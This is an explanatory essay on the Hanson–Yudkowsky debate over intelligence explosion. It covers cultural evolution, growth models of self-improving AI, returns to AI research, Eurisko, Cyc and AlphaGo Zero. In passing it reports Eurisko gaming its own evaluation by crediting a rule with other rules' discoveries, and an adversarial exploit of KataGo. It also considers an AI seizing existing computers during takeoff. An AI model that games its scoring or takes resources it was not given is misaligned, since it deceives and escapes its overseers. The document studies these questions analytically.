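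Sir John Franklin's British expedition became trapped in the ice near King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in 1846. All 129 men died, although Netsilik Inuit families lived in the region. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel, and left in good health.

Nobody would explain these outcomes by saying the Netsilik or Yandruwandha had better brains. But Henrich chose the cases to illustrate his theory, and other differences also matter. Amundsen had a crew of six, while 105 of Franklin's men were still alive when they abandoned their ships, probably far more than the land could have fed. The explorers were also weak and had little time to experiment. Their deaths are good evidence that intelligence can't quickly replace local knowledge when food is short, but they don't show that it never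 could.

### Henrich's model of Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that its people then slowly lost some of their technology. In 2004 Henrich proposed that there were too few of them to keep it up. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, by luck or insight. The average skill then changes each generation by

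change in skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who share knowledge, α is how far a typical copy falls short, and β is how much copies vary. More people produce more lucky copies, so skill rises if N is large enough and falls if it isn't. A harder skill has a higher ratio of α to β.

| Difficulty (α/β) | People needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 6 | about 230 |
| 7 | about 620 |
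| 8 | about 1,700 |
| 9 | about 4,600 |

If Tasmania had around 4,000 people, a common estimate, its people could keep a skill with a difficulty of 8 but would gradually lose one with a difficulty of 9.

Because the population size, N, appears as a logarithm, a group that learned slightly more accurately could maintain the same skills with far fewer people. Reducing the difficulty from 9 to 6 has the same effect as making the population twenty times as large. A model meant to explain the importance of shared culture therefore also makes learning ability extremely valuable, which favors Yudkowsky's position. Hanson can reply that good teaching or a written manual would also reduce the difficulty of a skill, so it doesn't depend only on the brain.

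Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected the model in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They argued that people in small societies mostly learn from their parents, not from the most skilled person available, and that if everyone learned from their parents, population size would have no such effect. They also questioned whether people would give up a skill just because they became worse at it. A community whose nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100 might keep using them.

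Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, answered that people need to copy the best person only some of the time. Henrich's original paper had multiplied the whole right-hand side of the equation by the share of learning that comes from the best person, so a small share slows the change but doesn't move the population threshold. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues also cited evidence that people in small societies do learn from experts. Some Penan hunters in Borneo, for example, learned from another group how to lure pigs and deer by imitating macaques. On the nets, they replied that many tools fail completely without one part, as a bow does without its string.

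Henrich and colleagues defended the model's assumptions well, but the Tasmanian evidence is weak. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only kind of artifact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and these were simple to make. Later Tasmanians made baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which were harder to make. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depended on it.

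The loss of skill is clearer in Tonga, where a women's weaving technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition disappeared after European contact. Weavers later began to reconstruct it from a worn museum specimen. But so much else changed after contact that population size may have had little to do with the loss.

### The dispute over population size

Pacific islands offer a broader test because the sea limited contact between them. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Boyd compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island societies around the time Europeans arrived. They counted both the tools and their working parts. As Ridley explains, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap as 16.

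Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. If population explained the whole difference between those two, each doubling would add about 24% more kinds of tools, a modest increase for twice as many people. Ten societies are also a small sample, especially when one is so much larger than the others.

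In 2016 Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside another possible cause of differences in toolkits. Two of them, including Kline and Boyd's, supported an effect of population size, and six did not. Four of those six found that toolkits were related only to environmental risk, which suggests that people carry more specialized tools where a failed hunt is more dangerous.

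Henrich and colleagues objected that the six studies were not independent, because several used the same or very similar data, and that one contained no statistical test. They also thought the studies had measured the wrong populations, since the model concerns the number of people who share knowledge, while the studies used census figures for local groups that traded and intermarried with their neighbors. One dataset treated nine Shoshone groups as separate populations. The census figures were also doubtful. For 15 Californian groups, the source used for most of the negative results matched a careful historical review only once, and it gave 360 people for one group where the review gave 3,900.

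These faults are serious, and errors that large could easily hide a real relationship. But poor measurements don't support the theory either. If nobody knows how many people shared knowledge, the theory's defenders can blame almost any negative result on the wrong number.

The most consistent pattern is a difference between farmers and foragers. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, *Expanding the causal menu* notes, environmental risk usually predicts toolkits better than population size does. Farmers can settle in larger numbers, keep heavier equipment and specialize. The difference therefore fits Hanson's view that growth accelerated as economies became larger and denser,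 but it gives less support to the idea that population growth explains the first human advances.

Neither side denies that people inherit most of what they know. They disagree about whether larger populations accumulate more knowledge to pass on. If population size mattered little, explorers would still starve without local knowledge, but Hanson would have a weaker case that a large world out-innovates a small team.

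The kind of technology may matter too. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* that population size plays a much smaller part in models of cumulative culture when complexity is defined as how strongly a technology's parts depend on each other. Hanson describes minds as complex in this way, so the number of developers outside a project may be less of an advantage than he assumes.

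### Whether brains stayed the same during the Holocene

Yudkowsky treats the human brain as roughly constant over the last ten thousand years. Hanson's explanation of farming and industry is simplest if that is true, but neither fossil nor genetic evidence fully confirms it.

In 2021 the anthropologist Jeremy DeSilva and three colleagues analyzed 985 skulls and concluded that human brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once they shared knowledge and made decisions in groups, and compared this with brain evolution in ants. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalyzed the data in 2022 and found no such decrease. More than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, which left few from around the time of the supposed change. DeSilva's team replied that brains have shrunk, and that when and why they did are still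 open questions.

Even the larger estimates of the decrease in brain size, about 10% since the end of the last ice age, might imply only a small change in ability. Among people today, 10% is roughly one standard deviation of brain volume, and volume correlates with intelligence test scores at about 0.2 to 0.3. If the same relationship held over time, a 10% decrease would lower average IQ by three to five points. That would slightly support Hanson's argument, since human power would have grown enormously while brains got a little worse.

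Genetic evidence points the other way. In 2024 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues compared the DNA of 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with that of 6,510 people living today. They found signs of natural selection at hundreds of places in the genome, and variants now associated with higher test scores and more schooling had become more common.

They got this last result from *polygenic scores*, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. These scores explain only perhaps 5% to 10% of the differences in test results. If a score explains 10%, a rise of one standard deviation in the score predicts a gain of about five IQ points. The true change could be larger, because selection would also have affected variants that the score misses. It could also be close to zero, because researchers derive the scores from people in modern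 societies, and the variants may have spread because of some other effect they had on early farmers. Scores also partly reflect differences in ancestry and upbringing, and they predict less well in populations unlike the one used to construct them. The result also covers only western Eurasia, and people in several other regions invented farming independently.

A slow genetic change in ability would be hard to rule out. If half of the variation in ability is inherited, average ability could rise by 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) over ten thousand years, or about 400 generations, if the parents in each generation scored just 0.075 points above their generation's average. For the same rise in the 12 generations since 1700, they would have to score 2.5 points above it every time. But in twentieth-century Iceland, people with more of the genetic variants linked to schooling had slightly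 fewer children. Japan went from a mainly farming economy to an industrial one within two or three generations of 1868, which is also too fast for genes to explain.

Hanson's explanation of industry therefore looks safe, but his explanation of farming looks less so. A genetic change would undermine the farming explanation only if it accounted for much of the acceleration and happened at about the right time in each place where farming began. A smaller change would still matter for Yudkowsky's reading. If brains improved by even a few IQ points while knowledge was growing, some of the growth attributed to knowledge may have come from better brains, and the returns to intelligence could be higher than they appear. Because both would have increased together, the record could not show how much each contributed.

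### Minds outside the human range

Giving a student five teachers instead of one shows how much extra knowledge helps a human learner, but a much better learner might need only one teacher or might benefit far more from all five. The only non-human participants, Derex and Boyd's programs, reasoned less well than people, so none of these experiments tested a better learner.

A more capable mind might have noticed sooner that the nardoo was harming Burke and Wills, but it would still have needed to know some chemistry, run careful trials, or ask the Yandruwandha. We can't tell from the explorers' deaths how much extra intelligence would have shortened that process.

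Amundsen's two winters matter more for the forecast because they show that acquiring knowledge can be much faster than creating it. He learned in months what the Netsilik and their ancestors had worked out over centuries, which supports Yudkowsky's view that a newcomer can catch up. But he had willing teachers and learned only what they already knew, so his case isn't evidence that a newcomer could overtake them.

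## Growth models of self-improving intelligence

The learners in the experiments on human groups all had roughly fixed ability. A self-improving AI would use its ability to raise that ability further, and in 2008 people could study this only in theory. Yudkowsky and Hanson both argued from simple growth models, which describe how something's rate of growth depends on its current size. Economists have since turned their disagreement into a question they can partly answer with data on AI research.

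### Yudkowsky's reactor

Yudkowsky's first model was a nuclear reactor. In his November 2008 post "Cascades, Cycles, Insight", he described the first one built, which Enrico Fermi's team assembled from uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes.

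If k is 0.9994, a burst of neutrons dies out. If a steady trickle of neutrons enters from elsewhere, the total levels off at 1/(1 − k), or about 1,700, times the trickle, just as knowledge levels off in the model of transmission fidelity. If k is 1.0006, as it was in Fermi's reactor on 2 December 1942, the neutrons keep multiplying. Fermi's doubled every two minutes until he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. Yudkowsky argued that a slightly larger pile of the same bricks can behave completely differently. An AI project might likewise make improvements that each lead to few others, until one more pushes it over the threshold.

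The comparison assumes that every round of improvement is like the last. Yudkowsky called it inexact, because nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, but he thought one could still ask for an AI's average multiplication factor. That average may not stay constant. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.5 others at first, and this number falls by 10% each round as the easy ideas run out. Each of the next four rounds is larger than the one before, reaching about 2.7 times the size of the first, and then the rounds start to shrink.

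The length of each round also matters. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky explained that about 0.6% of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor were released late, and that the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reactor's output would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI research, the delay is the time needed to test an idea, train a model or build a chip factory. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff requires a k well above 1 and short rounds.

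### Researchers who run on their own computers

His second model starts from Moore's law. Computers have grown exponentially faster while the human researchers improving them have thought at a constant speed. In "True Sources of Disagreement" (December 2008), he asked what would happen if the researchers were programs running on the computers they improve.

Let y be the thinking time that the researchers have accumulated, and let computer speed be e^y. Humans accumulate thinking time steadily, so y = t and speed grows as e^t, which is the ordinary Moore's law. Researchers inside the computers accumulate it as fast as the computers run:

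dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t)

C is a constant that depends on the starting point. Computer speed is then 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches C. Yudkowsky also used y loosely for computer speed, but the equation follows from Moore's law only if y is thinking time. In a simpler version, the first doubling of speed takes 18 months, the next takes 9 because the researchers think twice as fast, the next takes 4.5, and so on, so the total never exceeds 36 months. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published a similar model in 1985.

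This model assumes that research needs only thinking time, and that each doubling takes as much thought as the last. By the twentieth doubling, factories would have to produce a new generation of chips in about 90 seconds. Yudkowsky claimed only that progress should be much faster than the old Moore's law; he did not expect speeds to become infinite. By 2013 he thought new chips would matter little, because an AI would improve its algorithms or take over existing computers rather than wait for a factory.

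Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the *generation time*. He proves that if this time has a minimum above zero, ability can't become infinite on a finite date, however much each round adds. Suppose new chips arrive at least three months apart. Yudkowsky's researchers then speed up for about two and a half years, after which computer speed doubles every three months. Growth is then ordinary exponential growth, but speed still increases sixteenfold every year.

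### Hanson's objections

Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. In "Wrapping Up" he wrote that dozens of factors usually grow together, many of them speeding each other up, and nearly always produce exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. He argued that anyone can produce growth to infinity in a model by picking two factors that help each other and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. He thought a real foom would require a feedback loop much stronger than everything that dampens it.

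He is right that mutual help isn't enough. Suppose better tools (x) lead to more discoveries (y), and discoveries lead to better tools:

dx/dt = a × y and dy/dt = b × x

Both end up growing exponentially at the constant rate √(ab). Growth accelerates in Yudkowsky's model because it makes the stronger assumption that doubling the speed of computers also doubles their percentage growth rate. Hanson added that a model in which only speed counts misses a great deal, since a company like Intel willingly accepts slower workers in exchange for lower pay or more experience.

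Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of "little black boxes" that behave like people but cost less and never become faster or better designed. Hanson answered that specialists had spent decades testing models of economic growth. Yudkowsky replied that those tests covered only humans. But he knew less about this research than he had thought. Two weeks earlier, he had suggested that economists don't study where discoveries come from, and he withdrew the remark when Hanson and a reader pointed him to research on the subject.

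Hanson's older paper, "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", models an economy in which computers can do human jobs. Adding machines normally brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are only so many people to work with them. This limit disappears if machines can also be the workers, because the economy can then build as many workers as it needs. In the model, computers at first raise wages by making people more productive, but later they replace people and wages fall. Growth becomes at least ten times as fast, with the economy doubling in months.

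Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2013 report that the paper considers computers that match human workers but not minds that surpass them. Hanson's model therefore lets the number and cost of minds change, whereas Yudkowsky's lets their speed change. Neither includes better-designed minds, which Yudkowsky considered the most important possibility.

### Evidence from brains, crowds and science

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is Yudkowsky's attempt to fill this gap. He wanted to know the returns on reinvested cognition, meaning how much more capable a mind becomes when it works on improving itself. He described a "fizzle" with k below 1, a "combustion" with k slightly above 1, and an explosion with k far above 1 and short rounds.

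Yudkowsky relied most on the evidence from our ancestors' brains. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favor a smaller brain and the energy saved would go elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. But brains grew even as, in his view, their workings improved, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used. He also observed that the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from earlier hominids to *Homo erectus*, so improvements don't seem to have become drastically harder to find.

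Selection for intelligence was probably growing stronger as the human brain evolved, as Yudkowsky noted, which could have hidden the fact that further gains were getting harder. The benefits of greater intelligence may also have come from having more culture to learn. At most, the fossils suggest that returns did not collapse on the way to the human brain, and they contain no information about returns beyond it.

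Yudkowsky thought that adding more minds would help less than making them bigger or faster, and that designing them better would help most. He cited chess champion Garry Kasparov's 1999 victory over "The World", a team of thousands who chose their moves by online vote. But voting combines expertise poorly, and scientists don't make discoveries that way. His better example was Intel, which had not doubled its research staff to produce chips twice as fast. This fits his earlier point that progress needs many rounds.

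The evidence from science and technology was mixed. The number of scientific papers doubled about every 27 years, but by one estimate American productivity growth fell from 0.75% a year before the 1970s to 0.25% afterwards. Chess programs needed exponentially more computing power for steady rating gains. But better algorithms let one program score about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, using a fifth of its computing power.

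Yudkowsky concluded that no single growth law covered all these cases and that researchers should model the causes behind each one. He compared his argument to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical pattern can break down when the behavior behind it changes. Yudkowsky expected this to happen to Moore's law once AIs did the research.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no way to estimate the chance that extra computing power alone would start an intelligence explosion, and that he didn't know the minimum an AI would need to start one. Fermi could calculate k because he understood uranium, but nobody understood possible minds well enough to do the same. Yudkowsky also granted that growth records could hardly show whether humanity's rise was a one-time gain, and he wrote that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. The evidence he collected gives some reason to expect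 faster progress from better minds, but it can't support a forecast of weeks instead of decades.

### Chollet's argument from science

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, cited science as evidence against an intelligence explosion in his November 2017 essay "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion". He thought science was perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, because its discoveries lead to instruments, software and methods that help scientists discover more. But he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear. He wrote that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, although the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years.

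In his view, scientists find the easiest discoveries first, need ever more training, and struggle to coordinate as their fields grow. He expected self-improving AI to run into similar obstacles. Like Hanson, he thought most human intelligence lies in civilization rather than in the brain.

Yudkowsky replied the next month. He cited the growth of world economic output over almost any period as a counterexample to Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems don't achieve exponential progress in practice. His earlier argument about the protected level also applies here, since scientists improved their instruments but not their brains.

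Chollet measured the importance of discoveries and Yudkowsky measured the economy, and the first may grow linearly while the second grows exponentially. Neither trend shows how much a given amount of research achieves, because the number of researchers was also growing exponentially. To learn whether a self-improving system would speed up, we need to compare the growth of research effort with the growth of its results.

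### Returns to research

Economists make this comparison with an equation that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, apply to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure as efficiency, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. E is research effort. λ says how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the pace, while a lower value means they partly duplicate each other's work. β says how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

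growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

Now suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If software becomes twice as efficient, twice as many AI researchers can run, so E = kA (here k is just a constant). Substituting this gives

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if r = λ/β is greater than 1. The ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so progress speeds up if doubling efficiency takes less than one doubling of effort.

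| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Growth rate is proportional to | A^0.1 | A^(−0.15) |
| Growth rate after A rises tenfold | 26% higher | 29% lower |
| Growth rate after A rises a millionfold | 4 times as high | about an eighth as high |

When r is 1.2, the equation eventually reaches infinity, but software has to improve ten billionfold before progress is ten times as fast. An r slightly above 1 therefore implies much slower acceleration than in Yudkowsky's foom.

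An r below 1 can still allow a large burst of progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research nonprofit Forethought, treats the initial speed-up from automating research separately from r. Suppose automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately becomes about four times as fast. If r is 0.8, progress then slows, but doesn't return to its old pace until software has improved ten thousandfold. If software efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, that improvement would take less than three years instead of five.

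The equation can also be used to check Yudkowsky's argument about Moore's law. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that keeping the law going took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Effort therefore doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so r is around 5. Returns did diminish, but far too little to stop the loop. However, Bloom's team measured effort by research spending, which covers equipment as well as people, and faster AI researchers would not supply the equipment.

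### Estimates for AI software

For AI software the estimates are much closer to 1:

- 0.83 for computer chess (range 0.53 to 1.12), from Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024.
- 1.2 for computer vision (0.4 to 3.6), from Forethought.
- 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21), from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.
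- 1.07 for the efficiency of running AI models (0.45 to 2.52), from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

Only the language-model range lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warned that their measures of research effort and results were very imperfect. For example, they measured the number of researchers by counting the people publishing in a field, which misses anyone in a neighboring field whose work helped. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls accelerating growth plausible but the evidence inconclusive.

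These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Chan and colleagues note that computing power grew rapidly over the years the estimates cover, so some gains credited to better software may have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

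Chan and colleagues nevertheless calculate what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply. They average the figures for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If efficiency doubles in 4.5 months at first, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas economists usually assume that extra researchers get in each other's way. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, so the timing depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as on r. With the λ of 0.6 and β of 0.5 from the table, it takes five years.

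All of these estimates come from adding human researchers, not from making researchers smarter. Tadepalli objects to treating the two as equivalent. Under the standard equation, enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Yudkowsky made the same objection to trying to replace one human with several chimpanzees.

Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli says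 this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only sample from uncertain and conflicting estimates.

### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, as objecting that if ideas and experiments each need the other, software progress can accelerate only until a shortage of computing power holds it back. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly ideas and experiments depend on each other, but pointed out that such dependence is common elsewhere in the economy.

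A version of the formula Hanson used to join growth modes shows how much this matters:

research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labor, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose K stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to a million. Research effort then rises about 250,000-fold if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is −1, it less than doubles, however many AI researchers are added.

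Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labor can replace computing power. They found that labor could largely replace it if they ignored the growing size of the most advanced AI models, but could hardly do so if they assumed that experiments have to grow along with those models.

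The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and better researchers might learn to predict more, but some ideas help only at large scale. The estimates of r near or above 1 don't resolve this disagreement, because they come from a period when laboratories kept adding computers. If experiments have to be large, an explosion could stall even though r appeared to be above 1.

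### Content, raw intelligence and locality

None of these models separates content from raw intelligence in the way Hanson and Yudkowsky did.

| Term | What it measures | Closest equivalent in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| e^y | How fast AI researchers think | The speed component of raw intelligence |
| A | The combined effect of all past software improvements | Content and architecture mixed together |
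| E | The amount of research labor | The number of minds, adjusted for their ability |
| Share of research tasks AI can do | Which tasks are within its reach | Raw intelligence, plus any specific skills it has learned |

The most important term, A, has the same value whether the gain came from a thousand small tricks or three deep insights, so an r above 1 is compatible with both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views of minds. Ord goes further and says that when A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labor, not of intelligence. He thinks it may still give a lower limit, since AIs could also work on becoming smarter.

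The equation also does not determine who owns the improvements. Suppose ten projects have the same number of computers and share every discovery immediately. They then all use the same software, so A is the same for each. If r is above 1, their progress accelerates without any of them getting ahead. This is close to the world Hanson described, in which the AI industry as a whole grows explosively.

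Now suppose that two of them keep everything secret, and one starts with software 10% better than its rival's. The equation then gives these leads:

| Improvement in the rival's software | Lead if r = 0.8 | Lead if r = 1.2 | Lead with Chan and colleagues' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Tenfold | 7% | 13% | 27% |
| A hundredfold | 5% | 16% | 89% |

Without sharing, an r above 1 widens the leader's advantage. The advantage grows only slightly at first if r is 1.2, but it soon becomes large with Chan and colleagues' figures. A local explosion therefore requires both strong returns and a barrier to copying, such as secrecy.

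Partial sharing may not be enough to prevent one. Ord points out that faster progress widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a project that copies everything three months late has software about 63% as good as the leader's. If progress becomes ten times as fast and copying still takes three months, the copier's software is only about 1% as good. To stay as close as before, it would have to copy each improvement within about nine days.

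## What AI systems show about knowledge and learning ability

Researchers can separate knowledge from learning ability better with AI systems than with growth models, because developers choose what each system starts with and what it learns from, which nobody can do for a society. For example, developers can give one program millions of facts and another only the rules of a game.

### Eurisko and Cyc

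In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. He built one of them, Eurisko, around 1980. It used rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases, and stored them in the same form as the ideas it was working on, so it could use one rule to improve another. Lenat entered it in a tournament of Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet on a fixed budget. Eurisko won in 1981 with a swarm of slow, heavily armed ships, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. But Lenat went through its results each morning and threw out the bad ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

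Eurisko's improvements didn't keep leading to more improvements. One rule earned a high rating just by adding its own name to the record of other rules' discoveries. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown also explained why an earlier program, AM, had found so much interesting mathematics. Lenat had written AM in the programming language Lisp, which can express many mathematical ideas briefly, so a small change to one idea often produced another that made sense. This was much less likely in other subjects.

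Yudkowsky thought Lenat's Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, but that it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Lenat decided that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project in which people enter common-sense facts by hand in a logical language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. He hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to read and learn for itself. In 1993 he and his colleague R. V. Guha called content the bottleneck in AI and said they changed Cyc's design only when new content required it.

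Hanson found this reasonable and defended the project in a December 2008 post called "I Heart Cyc". He added that a local explosion was less plausible if Lenat was right. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed. But he thought Cyc held such a small fraction of common sense that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

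Yudkowsky replied that nearly all of Cyc's knowledge was fake. As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. If Cyc stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France, it would now store only that G17 has relation G4 to G902. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as before, but Yudkowsky thought Cyc would be left with little more than counting and some simple logic. Hanson objected that replacing every word a person hears or speaks would also destroy their ability to converse.

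Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, make the test look less decisive. They receive words, or pieces of words, only as arbitrary numbers, and they learn how to use each number from the others that appear around it. If developers shuffled the numbers before training, a model would learn just as well, though shuffling them after training would ruin it. Random-looking symbols can carry a lot of knowledge if there are enough of them and they form rich enough patterns. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc had too little of this structure, but his test doesn't show that a computer can't get knowledge from words.

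Cyc never became the foundation that Lenat wanted. Lenat died in 2023, but his company, Cycorp, still has customers and lists about 25 million statements in its knowledge base. It withdrew the free version of Cyc in 2017. The leading AI systems do not need Cyc's knowledge. Hanson conceded in 2011 that Cyc might not have enough content yet, or might have the wrong content or format.

One of Hanson's suggestions in the exchange has held up well. Yudkowsky had pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, and that a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that researchers should develop whatever weak abilities might lead to stronger ones, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be the best place to start. Language models later followed a similar path, though they learned from text rather than from hand-entered facts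 like Cyc's.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with no human knowledge of Go except the rules. The version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned to imitate human games. AlphaGo Zero instead learned by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. Before each move, a single neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and the program used these guesses to search ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network alone, so the developers trained the network to imitate the search and to predict who would win. This training improved the network, which in turn improved later searches.

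After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played less well.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero's success as evidence for his side. People had developed Go tactics over centuries and taught them to children from an early age, but AlphaGo Zero played better without being taught any of them. He wrote, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". The program was also simpler than its predecessors, which had needed separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions. He added that Go programs had gone from never beating a professional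 to far surpassing any human in about two years, without any AI improving its own design.

Hanson replied that AI had often made fast progress in narrow domains, but that the dispute was about a system whose abilities were as broad as the world economy. He said computer science already had many simple, general tools with superhuman performance, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool, but saw no reason to think it was nearly the last one needed. He argued that most useful software combines simple tools in such complicated ways that its developers' main difficulty is managing the complexity.

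Go is also unusually easy to learn by self-play. Its rules never change, a computer can simulate it perfectly, and every game has a definite winner. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system but pointed out that people still needed centuries to learn to play it well. That comparison makes AlphaGo Zero's learning look more efficient than it was. It played 4.9 million games in those three days, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. At 0.4 seconds a move and roughly 200 moves a game, the self-play would have required about 1,500 machines running at once.

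AlphaGo Zero therefore replaced human content with a large amount of its own. It rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and later dropped some of them in favor of others. This is good evidence that an AI can do without inherited knowledge when experience is quick to gather and feedback is reliable. It is much weaker evidence about subjects like medicine, where a single trial can take years.

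More complicated games gave mixed results. DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, began by imitating nearly a million human games. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, another fast strategy game, learned by playing itself, but its developers rewarded it for reaching intermediate goals they had chosen and wrote rules for some of its decisions.

Self-play can also leave gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned mostly from games against itself. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, often by surrounding a ring of KataGo's stones that KataGo failed to defend in time. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the technique and won 14 games out of 15. KataGo was still far stronger than any person in ordinary play, but after millions of games it had not learned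 to counter a threat that a human player could spot.

### Simple designs and enormous amounts of text

In his reply about AlphaGo Zero, Hanson suggested that the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence in the future. Language models are the first artificial systems broad enough for this test, and the result depends on where one looks for complexity. Most of them use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A competent programmer can write a basic version in a few hundred lines. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The same procedure teaches it law, French and programming, without a separate component for each.

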